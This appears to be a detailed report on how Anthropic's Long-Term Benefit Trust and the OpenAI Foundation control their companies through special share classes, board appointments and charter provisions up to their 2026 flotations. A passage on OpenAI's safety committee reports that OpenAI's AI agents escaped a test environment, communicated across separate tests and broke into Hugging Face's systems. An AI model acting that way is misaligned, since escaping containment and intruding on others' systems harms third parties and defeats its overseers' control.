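Stein-Perlman softened his view after reading the charter. He noted that he was not a lawyer but said he found no major problems, which he called a small positive update. After trying to work out who held the voting shares, he tentatively described the threshold as "super reasonable".

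He had also worried that stockholders could control the trust through their power to enforce it. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and apply only if trustees break the trust's rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it. The explanation makes sense because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. But the trustees' duties include balancing stockholders' financial interests, so a stockholder might sue trustees who seemed to ignore profit entirely.

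Other participants in the discussion disagreed about what investors' behaviour showed. One doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if the trust could halt the company's work for months or years. Others answered that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the expected return is high. The investments are weak evidence either way, since an investor might believe that the trust has the power but will never use it.

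Fried and Reiter, whose paper criticised the Ben & Jerry's board, see the override as an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, the key difference being that a supermajority of investors can terminate the arrangement. They mostly agree with Stein-Perlman about what the provision does, but he wants protection against investors, whom they want to protect.

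### No override in the charter

In September 2026 Anthropic amended its charter again before going public. loops read the new version that October and found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

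Delaware's class vote makes that conclusion more plausible, because the trust holds all the Class T stock and could ordinarily veto a harmful amendment. The thresholds in the 2024 charter would then have been an additional requirement rather than a way to bypass the trust. Stein-Perlman had noticed that a clause in that charter seemed to stop Anthropic from weakening the trust as long as the Class T stock existed. He found this so hard to reconcile with the amendment clause that he assumed he had misread it. He also suspected that Anthropic's "failsafe" was actually in the trust agreement.

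An override in the trust agreement would avoid the class vote because stockholders would be changing the rules of the trust that holds the share, not the rights of the share itself. They might replace the trustees or alter their instructions. The Carlsberg Foundation's ownership rule similarly changed while the rights of its shares stayed the same.

There is good evidence that an override existed, because Anthropic and its lawyers both said so in 2023. Its terms are less certain. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts used one "harmonized" set of amendment procedures, so 75% and 85% are reasonable guesses for the trust agreement too. But nobody outside the company had confirmed those figures, and Anthropic could have changed them since.

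loops also found references to a private Voting Agreement that the trust appears to have signed. It might restrict how the trust chooses directors, or it might not affect that choice at all.

### Four directors, mostly late

According to Stein-Perlman's post on the charter, the trust was to elect its first director in September 2023. Eight months later, in May 2024, Anthropic announced the appointment of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. It announced at the same time that another director, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving, so the board still had four members.

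The trust could elect a second director from July 2024, but Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings did not join until May 2025. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, identified both Kreps and Hastings as its appointees in a January 2026 announcement by Anthropic (2026).

It is less clear what happened to the third seat in November 2024. Stein-Perlman believed that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, held the seat and that the trust left her in it, but he said he did not recall a clean source for this. His account would fit Delaware's rule that sitting directors stay until replaced. If he is right, an executive occupied one of the seats meant to make the board more independent of the company's usual pressures, although the trust could have replaced her.

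Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described him as a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who played a key role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic did not say who elected him, but loops inferred that the trust had, because the other seats were accounted for.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on 14 April 2026. Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. If Liddell was one of them, the trust had appointed four of the seven directors. The trust had taken about 17 months to use its right to a majority, and did so 13 months before the final deadline in the charter.

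### Kreps leaves

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, and loops presumed the reason was a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors elected by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by other stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). If the board ties, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally has the deciding vote, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The trust's directors could therefore no longer win a vote against the other three.

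The seat was still vacant on 7 October, more than four months later, although the trust still had the right to fill it. By then Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, in June, and amended its charter, in September. The trust had failed to use its right; no investor had taken the majority away. This is the easiest failure for a mission body to correct, and it gives stockholders no reason to complain.

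The vacancy may have made no practical difference. Directors do not have to vote with the people who elected them, and there is no public sign that the six split evenly on anything. But a majority is most useful in an unexpected disagreement, when the trust might not have had time to find a new director. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for the flotation, says that Class T directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members, which can be true even when one of their seats is empty.

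Even with all four directors in place, the trust's majority had limits. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions listed in a private agreement needed the support of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are 57%, so the trust's directors could not have approved such decisions alone. loops found that the September 2026 charter had dropped this rule but thought another private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

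### Vacancies among the trustees

The trust was also short of trustees for long periods. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Both places were still empty at the end of May 2024. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. That left Shah as the only one of the five original trustees.

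In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026), Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. That left Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, as the only trustees until Stubbs joined in October.

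Cuéllar's move shows a weakness in relying on trustees' financial disinterest. A trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company, and so have a reason not to antagonise its leaders. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, and the trust agreement may contain rules on such moves. A waiting period before trustees can become executives would reduce the risk.

The departures also changed the trust's expertise. Anthropic's main example of the trust's work was making sure the company tested for catastrophic risks, but by September 2026 none of the three remaining trustees was primarily an AI safety researcher. They could take advice, and their knowledge of security, economics and public health is relevant to many of AI's effects. But they would probably find it harder than a safety researcher would to challenge Anthropic's researchers on a technical question.

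### Did the trust change any decisions?

There is strong evidence that the trust influenced who sat on Anthropic's board, but only weak evidence that it changed any other decision. Neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have given a public example of such a decision by September 2026.

The trust did have regular opportunities to exert influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, committed the company to sending the trust quarterly reports on its compliance, including any shortcomings. One defender of the arrangement said in an online discussion that the trust also receives reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and that Anthropic consults it on changes to the policy. These arrangements don't show whether the trustees raised objections or whether the company listened.

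In Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, former trustee Bahl said she was impressed by how seriously the company's leaders took safety, and former trustee Robinson praised their commitment to public benefit. Their opinions carry some weight because both had seen the company from the inside. But both were speaking in a company announcement about their own departure, and neither mentioned a disagreement or a changed decision.

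The trust's choice of directors adds a little evidence about whether it made Anthropic more cautious, but is not enough to settle the question, because an ordinary board might well have chosen similar people. All four were senior business executives, and Liddell had experience of a large flotation, which Anthropic was approaching itself. The trust did not necessarily neglect its purpose, which includes stockholders' interests, and a successful executive may be better able than a specialist to stand up to a chief executive.

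Stein-Perlman's point about unused threats also applies to the trust. If the possibility of an override could restrain trustees, the possibility of losing a board majority could restrain Anthropic's executives. They might drop a risky plan before proposing it because they expect the trust's directors to object. Board minutes or an attendee's account could reveal such a case.

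## OpenAI's nonprofit moves its control into a class of stock, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and for ten years the nonprofit's board governed the business directly. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company through Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the Foundation's duties. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, can appoint only a majority of the board and answers to no public authority.

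### Control through management

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. It was a limited liability company, which lets its owners write most of their own rules. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, describes the nonprofit's power over the subsidiary as "management-level" control. The nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity in 2023, though. According to an earlier letter from the coalition, the subsidiary's operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission above all else. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

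On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days the directors agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

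A law firm that later reviewed the events found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors therefore still had the legal power to insist on the dismissal when they gave way, but using it might have left them in control of a company with almost no staff. No class of shares protects against that, because employees can resign however the votes are divided.

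### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit pursued charity in fields such as health and education. The nonprofit would have lost control because it would have been a minority stockholder with no special rights. In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival, led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a hostile takeover.

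OpenAI changed its plan in May after talks with the two attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant stockholder in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), acknowledged that the company had made several changes because of those talks.

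The company's certificate of incorporation authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one common share above the round 17.87 billion may be the Class N stock, which would make it a traditional golden share.

### Appointing and removing directors

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The board also has the power to remove them, but the agreement does not describe that power as "sole". The commitments that Delaware News (2025) published for Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, contain the same distinction.

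The omission matters because stockholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that Article V of the certificate lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the Foundation could have removed directors without cause.

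Investors would find this power hard to use. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. Even if they removed a director, only the Foundation could appoint a replacement. Not For Private Gain still warns that investors could remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Even without a vote, a director who wants to keep the job might become more cautious.

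Because the Foundation appoints the whole board, enlarging the board cannot turn its appointees into a minority.

### Changing or giving up Class N

The other stockholders cannot vote the Class N rights away by themselves, however large their majority. The agreement with California lists six acts that need the Foundation's prior written approval while it holds the stock:

- changing the company's corporate governance guidelines
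- amending the article of the certificate that states the mission
- selling material assets, or agreeing to a merger or other deal that the certificate treats as a liquidation
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating or issuing other stock that votes on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Class N holder

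The last of these applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", similar to the wording that protected the preferred stockholders of Avatex. It also covers changes to the bylaws, which Magnum used to disqualify directors of Ben & Jerry's. The word "disproportionately" leaves some room for argument, because a company could claim that a change hurt every class equally. Delaware's separate class vote might not help then either, because the courts have read it so narrowly.

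The agreement lets the company authorise more Class B stock, or issue it in an acquisition, without the Foundation's approval. These exceptions imply that Class B stock has, or could acquire, some vote on electing directors, which is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them. The agreement leaves further detail to "definitive documents".

OpenAI's arrangement has no known equivalent of Anthropic's "failsafe" override. The more obvious danger is that the Foundation itself will consent to a change or give up its Class N stock. The agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock, and the Foundation would lose its approval rights if it no longer held any.

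The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. The requirement does not mention surrendering the stock. The attorney general could argue that a surrender was a change of control requiring notice, and could also challenge it as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission. The protection would have been clearer if the requirement had expressly covered surrender.

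### A stake that new investors can dilute

The Foundation's 26% economic stake is separate from its Class N rights. It is ordinary equity, worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation, and new share issues can dilute it without affecting the right to appoint directors.

The 26% figure is now out of date. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, roughly 23% of the $852 billion valuation reported in June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). That estimate depends on which of the Foundation's rights to shares the coalition counted. In November, OpenAI was reported to have raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), at which a 23% stake would be worth nearly $290 billion. The new funding would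 have diluted the Foundation very little, because it amounts to less than 1% of the company's value.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better. But the Foundation's equity already gives it a reason to want a high share price.

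Dilution could still weaken the Foundation's control slightly, because its ordinary shares help protect directors from removal. If its stake fell to 15%, investors would need about 78% of the votes it doesn't hold to dismiss a director, down from 90% at the start. OpenAI has also suggested that AI developers each give the federal government 5% of their equity, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not ruled out using the Foundation's shares, which would reduce its stake.

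### The same people on both boards

Critics object most strongly to the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also became directors of OpenAI Group, so the people responsible for supervising the company's board were mostly supervising themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that opposed the restructuring, who asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

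Directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission and its public beneficiaries at the Foundation, but at the company they must normally balance the mission with stockholders' interests. If most of them put the company first, the Foundation is unlikely to use its power to replace them. Not For Private Gain argues that Class N stock would then mainly protect OpenAI's directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Critics similarly complained that the older industrial foundations protected incumbents.

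OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together. This defense has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would, and two separate boards might issue conflicting instructions in an emergency. The overlap also preserves part of the arrangement before 2025, when the nonprofit's board governed the business directly. But the Foundation could get better information through observers, which is how OpenAI handles the exceptions to the overlap.

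The agreement with California requires two exceptions. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receive its papers. Within a year of the recapitalisation, at least one other "current" Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The second exception came on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined only the Foundation's board. He also joined the safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was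 not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, accepts that this appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline. The wording leaves some doubt because "current" could refer to either of two dates. If it meant someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, one of those directors should have left the company's board, as OpenAI originally described the plan. Christiano counts if the director only had to be serving when the deadline arrived. Adding his expertise may be more useful than moving an existing director, and Not For Private Gain had itself asked for a new, independent director with relevant knowledge.

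Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who is an OpenAI executive. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and the *OpenAI Report Card* lists other business ties. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and the director Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties make it harder to rely on the directors who have them to put the mission ahead of revenue, though they do not show that anyone acted improperly.

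### What the safety committee has done

Directors must follow a stricter rule on safety and security than on other business. The company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also require the company to reduce risks or stop a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, not from the Class N stock. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 document that defined the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" matters.

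The public evidence that this committee has used its power is better than the evidence that Anthropic's trust has changed any decision beyond the choice of directors. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. He did not say what risks had concerned the committee or how long the delays lasted, so his testimony shows that the power works but not how much difference it made.

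A security failure that summer raised doubts about the committee's oversight. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents were communicating across supposedly separate tests, and the company took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

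The coalition's September review found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the same trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark doesn't fully describe the Foundation's role. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors would struggle to check the work of thousands of employees and would depend on the company to report its own mistakes.

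### What the attorneys general can enforce

The person or company that creates a private trust, called the settlor, can generally enforce only the rights that the law or the trust's terms give it. The OpenAI Foundation, like Hershey's trust, is a charity, so the attorneys general can sue if its directors breach their duties, regardless of what OpenAI's founders or investors want.

This gives the public an indirect way to challenge how the Foundation uses its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could intervene if the Foundation appointed or failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. The same would apply if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A court might well hesitate to overrule the directors on a difficult technical judgement. It would probably be easier to prove that they had considered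 the wrong interests than that they had misjudged a risk.

The agreement with California adds duties that are easier to enforce. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions that require notice. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to seek a court order before a change takes effect, but not the power to veto the change. Pennsylvania's attorney general sought such an order when Hershey's trustees wanted to sell the company.

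Private challengers have had less success. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, O'Brien reported. The dismissal did not settle whether the restructuring served the nonprofit's mission.

Public enforcement has its own weaknesses. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may have other priorities. Attorneys general may also protect local interests, as happened at Hershey. OpenAI's first commitment in California's agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

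### Before a flotation

The coalition Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock in September 2026 and that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. It rated the company as compliant on nonprofit control, but "potentially noncompliant" on prioritizing the mission in safety decisions, keeping its board independent and providing resources to the Foundation. The ratings come from critics working from public information, and no court has made such findings.

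OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market flotation in June. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A flotation would not by itself end the Class N rights, but companies usually rewrite their charters before listing, and new investors may ask for more votes. The Foundation could refuse any change that reduced its rights, though nine of the 11 people who would make that decision are also directors of the company.

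## Anthropic's flotation adds founders' and employees' votes beside the trust's, autumn 2026

Anthropic has already floated, as OpenAI is preparing to do. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under a new charter that kept the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. The charter also gave the seven co-founders just over half of the votes on almost everything else, and gave employees a vote on a few matters. Outside investors now have very little power over the trust, but the founders and employees together may be able to overrule it.

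### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. The "general vote" in the table below covers matters put to stockholders as a whole, such as a merger or the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
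| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the co-founders own, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class N keeps Anthropic's largest commercial partners out of the general vote. After the flotation, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, so the shares may be counted differently for the cap. Class N shares that Amazon sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert to Class A shares, which give the buyer votes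 that Amazon did not have.

Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, having received about 5% of the company. Bilanz reports that the fund could give money to non-profits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The fund therefore has a financial stake but no votes, the reverse of the trust's position. Bosch separates its charity from its voting trust in much the same way.

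### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. The table combines Zinner's account of the final prospectus with the list of directors that loops compiled on 7 October.

| Director in October 2026 | Who elected the director | Who fills the seat after the flotation |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
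| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust, before Jay Kreps resigned | The trust |
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | General vote |

The last row is partly inferred. Preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company floats, so common stockholders presumably gained the investors' separate seat in addition to the two they already filled.

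The founders' company casts 50.1% of the general vote, so it can fill all three of those seats. Together, the company and the trust choose the whole board. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

A chart in Zinner's article lists "an additional approval requirement" for one of the trust's four seats but doesn't specify whose approval the trust needs. This requirement may be why the preliminary prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

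It remains unconfirmed who holds the right to approve the trust's choice for the fourth seat. If it is the founders' company, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. The founders could not put their own candidate in the fourth seat, but they could keep it empty by rejecting the trust's candidates, leaving three directors on each side. Before the flotation, the chief executive normally broke ties, and if the new charter kept that rule, Dario Amodei's side would have the deciding vote. Requiring approval from the independent directors, for example, would weaken the trust much less.

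### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

The Class F share carries however many votes give it 50.1% of the combined Class F and Class A votes. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes, the Class F share must carry 0.501 / 0.499 times *A*, or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote.

Against 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share therefore carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 12.05 billion votes and keeps 50.1% of the total. With a fixed 10.04 billion votes, it would fall to 45.6%. Its votes also rise when a partner sells Class N shares, because those shares then gain votes. By comparison, a Danish foundation's ten-vote shares lose their voting majority once they shrink to one eleventh of the capital.

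*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary Class A shares each. With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, those holdings would raise the founders' vote by about 8.4 percentage points, to 58.5%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After that, their remaining ordinary shares would add only 1.7 points, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. Founders who give shares to charity may also still vote them, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

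Class T lets the trust elect a fixed number of directors, however many shares Anthropic issues, but gives it no vote of its own on mergers or other general matters. Enlarging the board could dilute the trust's fixed number of seats, so the prospectus promises it a majority of the authorised board.

Most large changes, including a sale of the company, now need support from both the trust's directors and the founders' company. The trust's directors can refuse to propose a merger or a charter amendment if they act together and all four seats are full, and the founders' company can vote down whatever the board proposes. The board alone decides some matters, such as dismissing the chief executive, without a general vote.

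### How the founders vote, and when their share ends

The seven initial members of the founders' company are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority of the founders who remain members decides how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so the other stockholders decide. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against a resolution, the Class F votes split the same way and the resolution fails.

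Four of the seven founders can control the share. If only three founders remain, two could control it and so decide every general vote at the company, although they still could not choose the trust's directors.

The share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Five would have to leave, which could take decades. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of his or her shares and keep a say, so the founders' charitable pledges should not speed this up. Anthropic has set no date for the share to end, although the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds and other shareholders, has long asked companies to end unequal votes within seven years of a flotation.

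Once Class F has gone, Class A holders will control the general vote, but they will find it harder to change the board quickly because its directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from 27 October, notes that companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. If each group included one of the three general seats, a buyer with a majority of the Class A votes would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and would still have only three of the seven directors.

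Longer terms could also slow the trust in replacing its own directors, if the terms apply to them. Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause. The trust's separate power to remove its directors would then matter more than it does while they face election every year.

A sunset usually transfers power from founders to ordinary investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's to leave the trust in charge, because the trust will still elect most of the board and no single holder will still have half of the general vote.

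### What can override the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would replace the earlier override, which depended on votes by the founders and certain investors.

Delaware's class vote normally stops other stockholders from removing a class's rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. An override by founders and employees would have to avoid that obstacle, and it could do so in several ways:

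- **A condition in the charter.** Section 151(a) lets a charter make a class's rights depend on an outside decision. The charter could say that Class T loses its seats if enough founders and employees vote to end them.
- **A power in the trust agreement.** Founders and employees could replace the trustees or change their instructions without touching the share.
- **A power over particular decisions.** They could reverse something the trust had done, such as the removal of a director, and leave its other rights alone.

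Mowshowitz's word "overrule" could describe any of these powers, but their effects would be very different. Reversing one decision would leave the trust able to act again, while ending the share would be permanent. The clause, the majority it requires and where it is written are all unconfirmed. The 75% and 85% thresholds in the 2024 charter are a poor guide to that majority, because they counted votes from preferred stock that a flotation normally converts to common stock.

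Other parts of the prospectus support the idea that the trust's rights can end. KSL reports that the prospectus sets out rules for what happens if the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. Anthropic says the rules are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". They show that Anthropic does not regard the arrangement as permanent, but they do not prove that anyone can override the trustees, who might themselves agree to give up the stock.

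If the stock passed to such a holder, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the public cannot sue to enforce them and the directors would no longer depend on trustees for their seats.

### What the employees' votes might do

According to the prospectus, Class E stock votes "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". This wording suggests that the employees' vote may be meant to protect something from the founders, perhaps the trust itself. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, because if an override needs both groups, each can veto it. The founders could not then dismiss the trustees on their own, even with a majority of the general vote.

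The list of matters and the way Anthropic counts the employees' votes are both unconfirmed. One vote per employee would give thousands of junior staff most of the power, while votes in proportion to seniority or shareholdings would favour people closer to the founders. The result would also depend on whether employees vote in secret, since the founders run the company and can influence employees' careers.

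Employees have some advantages in judging the trust, because they know more than public investors about the company's models and many joined because of its mission. But technology companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so a decision by the trust to delay a profitable model could cost employees money. Making Class E stock worthless does not remove this financial interest, because an employee can vote with a Class E share and still own valuable Class A shares.

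OpenAI's employees did not need votes to overrule its board in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped to bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's trust would face the same danger whatever the terms of the charter. A formal vote might be safer for the company, because employees could object without resigning and the charter could require a large majority. But it might also make a revolt easier to organise, since employees would give up much less by voting than by resigning.

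If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors have lost their part in the override, and this is the most important change from the earlier version. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter regarded investors' ability to end the arrangement as its main advantage over OpenAI's. That advantage disappears if only the founders and employees can now use the override.

The founders might also gain from ending the trust, and they would help decide whether it had failed. If Class T lost its seats while Class F survived, the general vote would presumably fill them, and the founders' company could then elect the whole board.

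### The case that founders shield the trust

Before the flotation, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, the founders' economic stake alone would have given them only limited influence among public shareholders.

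The trust benefits from some of this insulation. Without Class F, investors who bought a majority of the Class A stock could elect three directors, who would argue for higher profits at every board meeting. The investors would then need only one of the trust's four directors to agree with them, or one of the trust's seats to stay empty for long enough. They could also reject any merger or charter amendment that the trust's directors supported. With Class F, investors cannot do any of this unless the founders help them or disagree among themselves.

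The founders also have reasons to care about the mission. They designed the trust, and the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their pledges to give away most of their equity reduce their personal gain from a higher share price. But at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion, so a founder with that many shares who gave away 80% would still have more than $4 billion.

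### The case that they subordinate it

Anthropic created the trust to balance the power of ordinary stockholders. The founders are large stockholders, and some are also executives the board supervises. Giving them a lasting majority of the general vote strengthens the people the trust might need to restrain.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. His view fits the trustees' backgrounds in global health, economics, national security and physics, although Stubbs's experience advising the government on national security gives the trust some more technical knowledge.

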